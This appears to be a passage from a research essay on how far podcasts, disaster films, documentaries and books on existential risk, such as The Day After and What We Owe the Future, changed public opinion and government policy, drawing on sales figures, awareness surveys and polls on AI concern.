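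Treating podcasts and books as rivals is also somewhat artificial, since MacAskill's first appearance on *Making Sense* was publicity for a book. A listener who heard the interview and then bought *Doing Good Better* had to choose either the podcast or the book on the form.

### Do hosts challenge their guests?

Critics complain that podcast hosts seldom challenge their guests, and the most successful interviews were friendly. *The most successful EA podcast of all time* says the second interview succeeded partly because Harris was sympathetic and knew the subject. But listeners who trust a host may also trust a guest who doesn't deserve it. Harris also interviewed Bankman-Fried, and the University of Oxford named the two men consecutively in a list of significant pledges in March 2022, eight months before FTX collapsed.

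Harris was a friendly host, but he also asked MacAskill awkward questions. In 2020 he asked whether MacAskill's frugal life might put off rich people who would give more if they could also enjoy their wealth. In the 2026 interview on Making Sense, Harris warned that concern for shrimp and conscious computers could make the movement look absurd. MacAskill said the argument about shrimp had not convinced him, but he defended people who take strange moral ideas seriously, again citing the Quakers who opposed slavery. Harris also argued that the movement neglects whatever it can't measure, such as the influence of popular media on elections.

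Other hosts ask harder questions. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill said he was somewhat fond of an old charity that helps Scots in London, because it shows how a narrow mission can become absurd over the centuries. The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether liking something inefficient meant that MacAskill was not really a utilitarian. MacAskill said he was neither a utilitarian nor a pluralist (someone who believes in several basic values). In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel spent about four hours giving Yudkowsky reasons why AI might not kill everyone. Openly hostile interviews seem rarer, perhaps because authors can choose which invitations to accept.

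Listeners can also reach harsher conclusions than the host. After Harris and MacAskill discussed FTX in 2024, one listener wrote in *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA* that the beliefs behind Bankman-Fried's gambles were dangerous, and that effective altruists should dissociate from any leader or organisation that still held them.

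## Do disaster films and documentaries change what viewers believe?

Disaster films reliably make people think about a danger, usually for a few weeks, but they rarely change which policies people support. The evidence is better than it is for podcasts because film release dates are known in advance, so researchers can question people before and after a release instead of relying on what members of a movement remember years later. They did this most thoroughly for *The Day After* (1983), about a nuclear war, and *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), about a sudden ice age.

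### A nuclear war on prime-time television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, directed by Nicholas Meyer. It follows farmers, doctors and airmen in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack, which kills some at once and others slowly, from radiation sickness. Overpeck's *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012) gives an audience of about 100 million, while other estimates are nearer 80 million. The film's writer, Edward Hume, listed Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* among his sources, so the film probably brought Schell's picture of nuclear war to far more people than the book had.

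Nearly everyone involved expected *The Day After* to change minds. The Defense Department would help make the film only if the script made clear that the Soviet Union had started the war, and the film-makers refused, according to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023). Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, got hold of early copies and organised viewing parties. One activist told *The New York Times* that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

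Supporters of Reagan's defence policy had similar fears. In a memo held by the Reagan Library (2022), someone who had seen the film asked permission to answer it in *The Wall Street Journal* before the broadcast. The writer warned that, given the film's impact, complaints about its technical quality would seem "mere quibbling or worse". Doctors who opposed nuclear weapons kept the next day free for distraught viewers, but the helplines stayed mostly quiet.

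*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports a telephone survey taken that same evening. The team, which included William Adams of George Washington University, called random samples of Americans before the film began and after it ended. Opinions about weapons and nuclear war did not shift, and no new anti-nuclear movement followed. The one surprise was that the film helped Reagan, much as a crisis often increases support for a president. Part of the reason may be that the secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film to explain how the government's policy prevented such a war.

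Adams got a similar result in 1987 for *Amerika*, an ABC series with very different politics, in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank in Washington, reported that 49% of his sample thought the UN was doing a good job before the series, and 50% of those who watched it thought so afterwards. The share who believed the country spent too much on its armed forces fell from 45% to 42%.

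Psychologists found much larger effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more, rated their own chances of surviving one lower, had less wish to survive it and felt less able to do anything to prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they meant to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

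Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. It had been on the cover of *Newsweek* and in the papers for weeks, so people could learn a good deal about it without watching. Fiske's review *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), which draws on dozens of studies of the film, attributes the extra attention to the publicity rather than to the film itself. In one of those studies, a panel survey, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that people thought about nuclear war more if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others.

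In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) and fellow researchers predicted that the film would make viewers less willing to work against nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering any way to remove the threat. They questioned 63 undergraduates before and after the film, along with 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that the discussion had set non-viewers thinking about the subject too, but without the film's horrors in mind. Most other studies of the film did not find this pattern. The team's results do not support its prediction, though viewers could dislike nuclear weapons more without intending to do anything about them.

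### Why pollsters and psychologists disagreed

Pollsters and psychologists mostly asked different questions. Pollsters wanted to know whether the film had changed people's views on the freeze, defence spending or the president. Psychologists asked what people felt, what they pictured and how often they thought about it. Fiske sorted the results roughly as follows:

| What researchers asked about | Change after the film |
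|---|---|
| How often people thought about nuclear war | Rose among viewers and non-viewers, then faded after several weeks |
| Food, shelter, medical care and survivors after a war | People expected worse |
| Worry and hopelessness | Rose in some studies but not in others |
| Intention to act | Rose, mostly in the form of seeking information |
| The freeze, arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |

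The film could hardly have increased support for a nuclear freeze by much, since about 77% of Americans already favoured one. It also didn't address policy, so a viewer who found it horrifying could decide that the country needed fewer missiles or that it needed more to deter an attacker.

Another reason, according to Fiske, is that people's existing reactions tend to grow stronger when an issue becomes more salient, whichever way they lean. A television news programme followed two politically active families who watched the film. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it would shake people out of their complacency, while the Levys called it propaganda to make Americans disarm. If both families came away more certain of their views, a yes-or-no poll on the freeze would record no change.

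The timing of the surveys probably mattered too. Crossen and colleagues took their first measurement on the night of the broadcast, after people had been reading about the film for weeks, so their starting figures already included any change the publicity had caused. Schofield and Pavelchak began two weeks earlier, so they could detect more of that change.

This does not explain every conflicting conclusion. Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was or on whether they felt able to help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak, whose earlier reports Fiske had used, later wrote that both had changed.

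Feeling able to help matters because, according to Fiske, activists held only slightly stronger opinions than other Americans but differed in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that ordinary citizens could prevent it. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, the film made people think about nuclear war more but left them less confident that ordinary citizens could prevent it, which could explain why so many who intended to act did so little. The experiments on fear described earlier are consistent with this, since frightening messages work better when they also tell people what to do.

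Some viewers did act that week. They telephoned anti-nuclear groups, mainly to ask for information, and called the White House, where operators needed a day to count the calls. ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, most of them in support of the film, or about one for every 100,000 people in an audience of 100 million.

### Did the film change Reagan's policy?

A film can also influence policy through one powerful viewer. Reagan watched *The Day After* privately before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". Popular accounts often add that it changed his mind about nuclear war and led to the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based medium-range missiles. Meyer, the film's director, liked to repeat a government friend's account of a screening for the heads of the armed forces, who sat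 as if "turned to stone".

Reagan wrote the diary at the time, so it is good evidence of his feelings, but it is much weaker evidence of a change in policy. He concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, both of which he already believed. In a radio address in April 1982, well before he saw the film, he had said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

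Scholars disagree about how much the film mattered. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan turned to a more conciliatory policy in January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. She thinks several shocks in the autumn of 1983 prepared him for this, including the film, a Pentagon briefing on plans for nuclear war, and Able Archer, a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a real attack.

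Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan went ahead and put new missiles in Western Europe, which the freeze campaign opposed. He also sped up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against missiles, but he had announced it eight months before the broadcast. Two days after the film, he told reporters that it "didn't say anything we didn't already know". The US and Soviet governments did not return to talks on nuclear weapons for more than a year.

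Both accounts could be right, since Fischer describes a change of outlook and Overpeck looks for changed decisions. But so much happened that autumn that nobody can isolate the film's influence. The film probably strengthened Reagan's existing horror of nuclear war. It is harder to credit the film for the treaty, which came four years later and needed a Soviet leader willing to sign it.

### A sudden ice age

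Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* opened in about 80 countries in late May 2004. In the film, melting ice shuts down the Atlantic current that warms the north, and within days a tidal wave floods Manhattan and much of the Northern Hemisphere freezes. Some scientists think the current could fail, but they don't think an ice age would follow within days. The film cost about $125 million to make, and between 70 and 100 million people saw it in cinemas that summer.

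Before the film came out, some scientists hoped it would finally make people pay attention to climate change, while others feared that audiences would ridicule the film and then climate change itself. Three research teams set out to measure its effect.

The largest American study, funded by a $98,000 grant from the National Science Foundation (2004), looked at the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) describes two national surveys, one a week before the film opened and one four weeks later, with extra interviews for people who had seen it. A later account by Anthony Leiserowitz, who ran the study, *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to expect a new ice age, and more willing to say they would change their own behaviour. These differences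 remained after he controlled for age, politics and similar factors.

He concludes that a film can have an effect "at scale", but his own figures suggest that the effect was limited. About 10% of Americans saw the film in cinemas. If it caused the whole 11-point difference, it raised the share of concerned Americans by about 1.1 percentage points, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

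Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned 301 filmgoers at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and just after the screening. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, did the same with 1,118 people in six German cities. Both teams asked almost the same questions each time, so they could compare each person's answers before and after the film.

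| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norwich: concern about climate change, from 1 to 5 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Norwich: likelihood of experiencing climate change in their lifetime, from 1 to 8 | 5.55 | 5.32 |
| Germany: climate change is "very probable" | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Germany: it is extremely dangerous for Germany | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| Germany: people can definitely or partly still hold it back | 44.7% | 55.1% |
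| Germany: it is not hard for me to do something about it | 57.6% | 59.2% |

The averages do not show how many viewers' level of concern stayed the same. In Norwich, 61% were exactly as concerned after the film as before, 26% were more concerned and 12% were less. Viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film never mentions, but not about AIDS, poverty or terrorism.

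In the German study, most of the people who stopped calling climate change "very probable" moved only to "rather probable". The share who thought it improbable rose from 9% to 11%. But the film-makers had hoped to make people take the danger more seriously, and Reusswig and colleagues had expected viewers to think climate change more probable after seeing the film.

They nevertheless concluded that the film had made people more willing to act, but their figures support a narrower claim. Viewers became more hopeful that humanity could still hold back climate change, and more of them thought the necessary measures were expensive but affordable. Their answers about themselves hardly changed, and the small rise in the last row of the table was not statistically significant. The film also made them keener for governments and businesses to take the lead.

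In Norwich, nearly 44% of viewers said afterwards that they would try to do more than they already did, and fewer than 5% saw no point in doing anything. They gave these answers to a researcher in the cinema foyer, and may not have followed through.

### How people can worry more about something they think less likely

People can come out of a film more worried about a danger but less sure that it will happen, because worry depends on how bad the danger would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer starts out 90% sure that climate change is coming and thinks it would do 10 units of harm. Her expected loss is 9 units. If she leaves only 80% sure but now thinks it would do 15 units of harm, her expected loss rises to 12.

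Reusswig and colleagues think the film also changed what viewers meant by "climate change". Before it, most Germans pictured slow warming that would mainly hurt distant countries, but the film showed New York freezing solid. When the second questionnaire asked how probable climate change was, viewers may have been thinking of the film's version, which they were right to consider less likely.

The Norwich viewers also had trouble telling where the science stopped. Most had followed the plot, and 83% correctly said that fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic had caused the disaster. But one complained in a later discussion that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". Several said they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC.

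Many films about extinction could make viewers who see through an absurd story a little more sceptical about the real dangers. The stories can be absurd because a film needs a fast, visible disaster, while many of the real dangers are slow or hard to picture.

### Who goes to see a disaster film

Self-selection is the biggest problem for the American study, which compared people who chose to see the film with people who did not. Suppose that 78% of the viewers were already concerned about global warming before they saw it. Then 6 of the 11 percentage points between viewers and non-viewers were already there, and the film caused only 5. Leiserowitz adjusted for politics and background, but two Democrats of the same age may still differ in how much they care about the climate, and the one who cares more may be more likely to see the film.

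The English and German studies avoid this error because each participant answered questions twice. But they measure the film's effect only on the sort of person who goes to see it. Only 5% of the Norwich viewers said they came because they were interested in environmental films, while 74% came because they liked the trailer. In Germany, 36% gave the climate as one of their reasons. The Norwich audience was therefore probably closer than the German one to the general public, or at least to its younger members.

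Neither study had a control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without seeing the film. Reusswig and colleagues admit that they lacked the time and money for one. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much people's answers changed because they had just seen the film and how much because they had guessed what the researchers were interested in.

*The Day After* drew such a large audience that its viewers can't have been very unusual. But the publicity also reached people who did not watch, so researchers had no unexposed group to compare them with. If the publicity made everyone in the country equally anxious, comparing viewers with non-viewers would show no effect.

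Political documentaries probably have the most selective audiences. Big Think points out that few Republicans went to see *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's attack on President George W. Bush, and that few non-religious people saw *The Passion of the Christ*. Most of those who did go came out more convinced of what they already believed.

### How long the effects last

A month after the Norwich screenings, Lowe and colleagues invited viewers to discuss the film, offering £10 for travel. Only eleven came. One had started to recycle more, and another had wanted to do something but "didn't quite know what". Most agreed that the urgency had faded as they got on with their lives. One man compared it to *28 Days Later*, a horror film that had left him wondering for about a month how he would protect his family from zombies.

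The German team telephoned some of its viewers after four weeks and could match 101 of them to their earlier answers. Before the film, 48 of the 101 had thought climate change very probable. That fell to 30 straight after the film and was 33 four weeks later, so most of the added doubt had lasted. The number who thought that protecting the climate would not be very expensive fell from 41 to 29 after the film, but rose to 52 four weeks later. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, given the small sample, or to the switch from a written form to a telephone call.

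Researchers have also followed the audiences of two climate documentaries. In *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), the former vice-president Al Gore lectures on global warming. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, viewers said they were more willing to reduce their emissions, but a survey a month later found little change in what they did.

The economist Grant Jacobsen studied the effect of Gore's film on sales of voluntary carbon offsets, which people buy to cancel out their own emissions. Sales rose by about 50% in areas where cinemas had shown the film, but a year later the difference had almost disappeared. This is some of the best evidence that a film has made people do something, because it comes from purchases rather than stated intentions. However, few of the decisions that would reduce existential risk are as small and easy as buying an offset, which someone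 can do the same evening.

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) mixes documentary footage with the story of an archivist looking back from a ruined world in 2055. Rachel Howell (2011) surveyed its British viewers before they saw it, straight afterwards, and 10 to 14 weeks later. The film made them more concerned about climate change, more motivated to act and more confident that they could make a difference, but none of these effects lasted until the final survey. Some viewers did report new habits, but the audience was unusual. They already knew a lot about cutting their emissions and often had links to campaign groups, which probably made it easier for them to turn brief enthusiasm into a habit.

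### What to expect from newer films

In Adam McKay's comedy *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers find a comet heading for Earth and can't get politicians or television presenters to care. McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change, but the film can affect what viewers think about the climate only if they make that connection. Viewers who miss it may conclude only that politicians are foolish.

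Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) shows American officials in the minutes after radar detects a single nuclear missile heading for Chicago, and ends before the missile lands. *The Day After* most clearly affected what people expected life to be like after a war, which Bigelow does not show. Her film seems more likely to affect beliefs about missile defence, or about how little time a president would have to decide.

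*The AI Doc* (2026) is a documentary in which the film-maker Daniel Roher talks to people who fear AI and people who welcome it. People who buy tickets are probably already interested in AI, as Howell's viewers were in the climate, so a survey of them afterwards would show little about the film's effect on their beliefs.

A streaming service could run a much better test by recommending a film to randomly chosen subscribers and not to others. Suppose that 20% of the first group and 10% of the second watch it, and that the share of worried people is one percentage point higher in the first group. The extra viewers, who make up 10% of the first group, must account for that difference, so the film made about one in ten of them worried. This would avoid self-selection bias, provided that the recommendation itself worried nobody. The service could survey both groups again three months later.

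### Attention

Films do more to get a danger into the news than to change people's opinions of it. *The Long Melt* (2015) cites Leiserowitz's finding that *The Day After Tomorrow* received more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the United Nations' climate panel. Big Think expected news coverage to be the main effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* too, since people who would never buy a ticket could still read about Gore's argument in the newspaper.

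There is some evidence that Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* made Americans more concerned about climate change. Skeptical Science describes an analysis in which Americans considered climate change more urgent when the media mentioned the film more often, though other news could have driven both. In Gallup polls, the share who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 36% two months before the film opened to 41% a year later, but it had already risen from 28% in 2003.

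This kind of attention is brief and starts earlier than campaigners tend to expect. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart counted visits to six websites about global warming in spring 2004. Traffic rose ten days before *The Day After Tomorrow* opened and stayed high until nineteen days after. Two of the organisations running these sites launched their pages about the film only when it reached cinemas, so they missed the first week of extra visitors.

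## How many people did these works reach, and did public opinion move?

*The Day After* reached 80 to 100 million Americans in a single evening. *What We Owe the Future*, the most heavily promoted of the longtermist books, sold about 100,000 copies worldwide, according to what seems to be the only estimate. Surveys from before and after its launch show no rise in the share of Americans who had heard of effective altruism. Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023, but the arrival of ChatGPT explains that better than any book does.

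### Copies sold

The best public sales figures come from BookScan, which collects only print sales from American retailers. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022), a weekly ranking based on BookScan, ranks MacAskill's book 18th for the week ending 27 August 2022, with 2,597 copies sold that week and 14,013 in total.

That leaves 11,416 copies for the launch week, including advance orders. This would have placed MacAskill's book second in that week's Publishers Weekly ranking, but it is missing from the top 25. The magazine doesn't explain why. Perhaps it left out bulk orders, or some shops reported late. If the total is right, sales fell by 77% from the first week to the second, as one would expect for a book that supporters had been ordering since March.

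A book's rank also depends on what else is on sale. The top book in MacAskill's launch week sold 14,693 copies, which would have placed it fourth the following week, when Jared Kushner's White House memoir came out and the top book sold 46,368.

*The New York Times* ranked MacAskill's book seventh on its hardcover list. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* shows Viola Davis's memoir in fifth place and Rinker Buck's *Life on the Mississippi* in sixth. BookScan recorded weekly sales of 2,500 to 3,100 copies for each of those two books in late August, so about 3,000 hardcover sales a week was apparently enough to reach the top ten that month. The newspaper also printed a dagger beside MacAskill's book, which it uses to mark bulk orders. Some of those orders came from university reading groups.

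The worldwide figure comes from *Contra Stone On EA*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the book had "sold only 100,000 copies" but gave no source. The number is plausible, because 14,000 American hardcovers in two weeks could grow to 100,000 with e-books, audiobooks, foreign editions and two more years of sales. But it is a round number in a post about something else, and it may include copies that organisations bought to give away.

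Publishers' own totals can be much higher than BookScan's. Simon & Schuster announced first-week sales of more than 300,000 for a book about Donald Trump, while BookScan had counted just under 78,000 hardcovers (Hershberger, 2026, *‘Regime Change’ Sells 300K Units in First Week*). The publisher's total included every format and unfilled orders. Comparing two books' sales therefore requires the same kind of figure for both.

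Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* came out in March 2024 and had sold 55,655 hardcovers in the United States by August, according to BookScan figures in Publishers Weekly (2024). More than four months after publication, it was still selling 2,960 copies a week, more than MacAskill's book sold in its second week. Jacobsen seems to have kept finding new readers, while many of MacAskill's early buyers came from his own movement.

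*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may have faded quickly too. It does not appear in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) for its third week on sale, when the book in 25th place sold 3,735 copies. It probably sold fewer that week, although the ranking can miss a book, as it did MacAskill's in 2022.

There seems to be no public sales figure for *The Precipice*. Even an accurate figure would not show how many people own the book, because 80,000 Hours mails free copies to people who join its newsletter. According to its page *What We Owe The Future*, it offers both Ord's book and MacAskill's this way. A free copy is probably less likely to be read than a purchased one, but it may reach someone who would never have bought the book.

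### Press mentions, searches and page views

A count of press mentions shows how often journalists wrote about a book, but not how many people read the articles or what they took from them. It also gives a long review and a passing remark equal weight. For example, an archive page titled *What We Owe The Future* lists eight posts on Alexander's blog that mention the book of that name. One is a full review, another tells readers they can preorder the book, and others bring it up only to discuss a different book.

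Search data are a closer measure of salience, since people search for things they are already thinking about. Google reports searches for a term relative to all searches in the same place, and leaves a place blank when there are too few to show. Lyman Stone, a critic of effective altruism, found that only two American areas, San Francisco and Boston, had enough searches related to the movement to appear. That suggests its audience was concentrated around technology companies and leading universities. He argued that the movement had made little difference, because charitable giving in those areas had hardly changed.

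Alexander's reply applies to most attempts to find a small movement's effects in national data. He guessed that 2,500 effective altruists lived among the Bay Area's ten million people, and that each gave 10% of their income, compared with 3% for the average person. They would raise the area's average by less than two thousandths of a percentage point, so a real effect would be far too small to see on Stone's graph, which was marked in steps of half a point.

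Wikipedia publishes daily page views, which help show when interest in an author rose. If visits to an author's page jump on the day of a television interview, the interview probably caused the jump. But page views count visits rather than people, and visitors may not agree with the author. MacAskill's page would have attracted readers in August 2022 because of his book and in November because of the collapse of FTX, and a yearly total would combine the two groups.

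### Who had heard of effective altruism?

Surveys can reach people who never bought the book or searched for its author. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 American adults in April 2022, four months before *What We Owe the Future* came out. It repeated the main questions several times afterwards, so its surveys provide a rough before-and-after test of the campaign.

Awareness is hard to measure because people claim to have heard of things they haven't. Most are probably not lying. The words "effective" and "altruism" are both familiar, and someone who is unsure may prefer not to look ignorant. Suppose that 2% of adults know the term "effective altruism" and a tenth of the others mistakenly think they do. Then 11.8% will say yes, and about five in six of them will be wrong.

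Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes how the researchers dealt with this:

1. They asked people to pick the terms they had heard of from a long list, without hinting that the survey was about charity.
2. Anyone who picked "effective altruism" had to say how well they understood it, explain it in their own words and recall where they had come across it.
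3. The researchers read the explanations and sorted them. To meet the "stringent" standard, a person had to write something they could hardly have guessed, such as that the movement uses evidence to get the most good out of donations or careers. The "permissive" standard also let in vaguer answers that probably showed real knowledge.
4. Near the end, everyone saw a list of invented names. The researchers dropped the 5% or so who claimed to recognise one.

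Some false claims were still counted. The list of terms included "gastronomic realism", an obscure phrase that 2.8% of the whole sample said they knew, compared with 10.4% of people who met the stringent standard. The researchers suspected that some of the people in the stringent group had looked up effective altruism before explaining it. Removing everyone who claimed to know gastronomic realism would lower both estimates by about a tenth.

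| Survey | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Permissive standard | Stringent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

The October 2023 figures come from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, in which the same researchers disputed a YouGov poll. YouGov had simply asked 1,000 Americans whether they were familiar with effective altruism, and 22% said yes. Rethink Priorities thought the true figure was "exceptionally unlikely" to be that high. Its own surveys between May 2022 and October 2023 showed no sign of a dramatic rise in familiarity.

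The table shows a fall, but coding written answers involves judgement, and the checks and samples may have differed between surveys. These differences seem to be at least as large as any effect the book had, so the fall does not show that the campaign made people forget the movement.

If the campaign had made effective altruism familiar to an extra 5% of Americans, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed, but they could easily have missed a smaller increase. The margin of error for the 2023 figure of 3% runs from 1.7% to 4.4%, a range equal to about seven million adults. MacAskill could have introduced a million Americans to the movement, ten for every copy sold, without the increase showing up in the surveys.

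Even so, few people had heard of MacAskill himself. In April 2022, 2.1% of people said they had. In 2025, after the magazine profiles, the television interview and the bestseller list, Rethink Priorities found that he and Nick Bostrom each scored 1 or 2%, about the same as a made-up name. By comparison, Peter Singer scored 11.2% in 2022 and Sam Harris scored 12% in 2025. Only 5% said they had heard of "longtermism", the word the campaign set out to popularise, while 8% claimed to know "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented.

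These 2025 results come from the second wave of Pulse, a repeated survey of American adults. Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 people in the first wave, between July and September 2024, and about 5,600 in the second. Awareness of the movement did not reliably change between the two waves.

National averages may hide what happened among the people MacAskill most wanted to reach. In 2022, 11.7% of Americans with a graduate degree met the permissive standard, compared with 3.7% of those who had finished only high school. In 2025, awareness was higher among graduates of certain elite universities than among other graduates. A national survey would not detect a campaign that reached a tenth of Stanford's students, even though such a campaign would matter a great deal to a movement of about 10,000 active members.

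### The effect of FTX

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 put effective altruism back in the news, but awareness of the movement had not risen by October 2023. If it had, nobody could have separated the effect of MacAskill's book from that of the collapse. Since both should have made the movement better known, the lack of a rise means that neither can have done so on a large scale.

Most people who heard about the FTX scandal don't seem to have connected it with effective altruism. In 2025, 20% of Americans said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% of FTX, while 12% said they knew of effective altruism. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* reported earlier that, of the 233 people in one survey who had come across effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or its founder when asked about the movement.

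The FTX scandal may have changed opinions of effective altruism more than it raised awareness of it. Between 65 and 70% of people who really knew the movement in 2025 felt positive about it, but those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower, averaging 4.4 rather than 5.6 on the stringent standard. A book might likewise have improved opinion among people who already knew the movement without raising awareness, and the fall of FTX would then have hidden the improvement.

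### Did people become more worried about AI?

People can worry about extinction without knowing any of these names, so polls about the danger itself better show whether opinion moved. The longest useful series on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

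| Date of Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | *What We Owe the Future*; collapse of FTX; release of ChatGPT |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | Spread of ChatGPT; two open letters about AI |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| June 2025 | 50% | |

The figure hardly changed in the year of MacAskill's campaign. His book is only partly about AI, so this is weak evidence that it failed. The December survey took place only about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when most Americans had not yet tried it.

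Then concern rose by 14 percentage points in under eight months. Tens of millions of people used a chatbot for the first time that spring, and AI was widely covered in the news. In March 2023, researchers and executives published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. In May, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Two surveys aren't enough to separate the effects of these events. But none of the main books about AI came out in those months, so a new one can't have set off the rise.

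Pew's question also doesn't mention extinction. Someone who fears losing a job, or is tired of fake photographs, could give the same answer as someone who fears that everyone will die. Answers to questions about the larger danger depend heavily on the wording. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A month later, 61% told Ipsos, in a survey for Reuters, that AI could threaten civilisation. That 15-point difference is about as large as the whole rise in Pew's series, and it probably comes more from the wording than from anything that happened between the polls.

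The last Pew survey in the table came three months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, which asked about existential risk as a cause for charity and about concern over AI, also came before the book. Either could serve as a baseline for measuring the book's effect on opinion if a later survey repeated the same questions. The comparison would be rough, because AI was improving quickly during the same period and that could also have changed opinion.

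The alarm of September 2026 would be even harder to attribute to separate causes, because Jacob Coxon's resignation post appeared in the same month as Lovely's book and the paperback of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A poll from that October would measure their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the post, a pollster would need to have asked the same question a few days before it appeared, without knowing the resignation was coming.

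### What can be credited to books

MacAskill's book sold too few copies for its readers to account directly for much of the change. The United States has about 260 million adults, so the 14-point rise in 2023 represents some 36 million people. If all 100,000 copies had gone to Americans, and every buyer had become newly worried, the national figure would have risen by 0.04 points. Even then, a survey of 6,130 Americans would be expected to include only two or three owners of the book.

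Books may have influenced public opinion indirectly, through a small number of readers. Elon Musk, who had recommended *Superintelligence*, signed the open letter of March 2023, as did Stuart Russell. Bostrom's and Russell's books had already set out the arguments that journalists looked for once ChatGPT put AI in the news. Without those books, coverage in 2023 might well have focused more on cheating in schools and less on extinction, though sales figures and opinion polls can't confirm this.

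## Did governments take up the books' ideas?

Governments have quoted these authors, used their terms and asked for their advice. They have much less often created new bodies or spent money to address the dangers the books describe. Where they did, Covid-19 and years of lobbying by the same experts mattered more than any book.

### A scale of policy uptake

The table lists the ways governments took up the books' ideas, from the weakest (a mention in a speech) to the strongest (funding in a budget).

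| What a government does | What it may leave unchanged |
|---|---|
| Quotes an author | The policy in the rest of the speech |
| Borrows a phrase or a number | What officials mean by it |
| Takes an author's advice on a subject | Its decision |
| Passes a law or creates a body | Whether anyone has the power to act |
| Spends money | Whether the danger falls |

The scale measures how much a government did, not why. Someone who advises ministers might have done so without writing a trade book. The scale also misses private influence, such as whatever effect *The Day After* had on Ronald Reagan.

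### Boris Johnson at the United Nations

In September 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the UN General Assembly that a typical mammal species lasts a million years, and that if this were a human life of 80 years, humanity would now be 16. He then quoted Toby Ord by name, saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble" (Johnson, 2021, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*).

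Few authors get such a prominent mention, but Johnson used it to argue for bigger pledges at the Glasgow climate conference that November. La Prensa Latina's *COP26 must be ‘turning point for humanity,’ says Johnson* reported that the speech was exclusively about climate change. Ord ranks climate change far below AI as an existential risk, but Johnson mentioned AI once, as a way to produce more food.

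The book didn't produce the policies in the speech either. Johnson had promised the speech's £11.6 billion of climate aid in 2019, before *The Precipice* came out. He also referred to Sophocles and Kermit the Frog in the speech, so his quoting the book is weak evidence that it influenced him.

### Martin Rees and the Lords inquiry

Martin Rees had a more direct route, because he sits in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Britain's Parliament. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Arbuthnot credits Rees with suggesting a special committee on how the country assesses and plans for risks. The Lords appointed the committee in October 2020, with Arbuthnot as chair and Rees among its twelve members.

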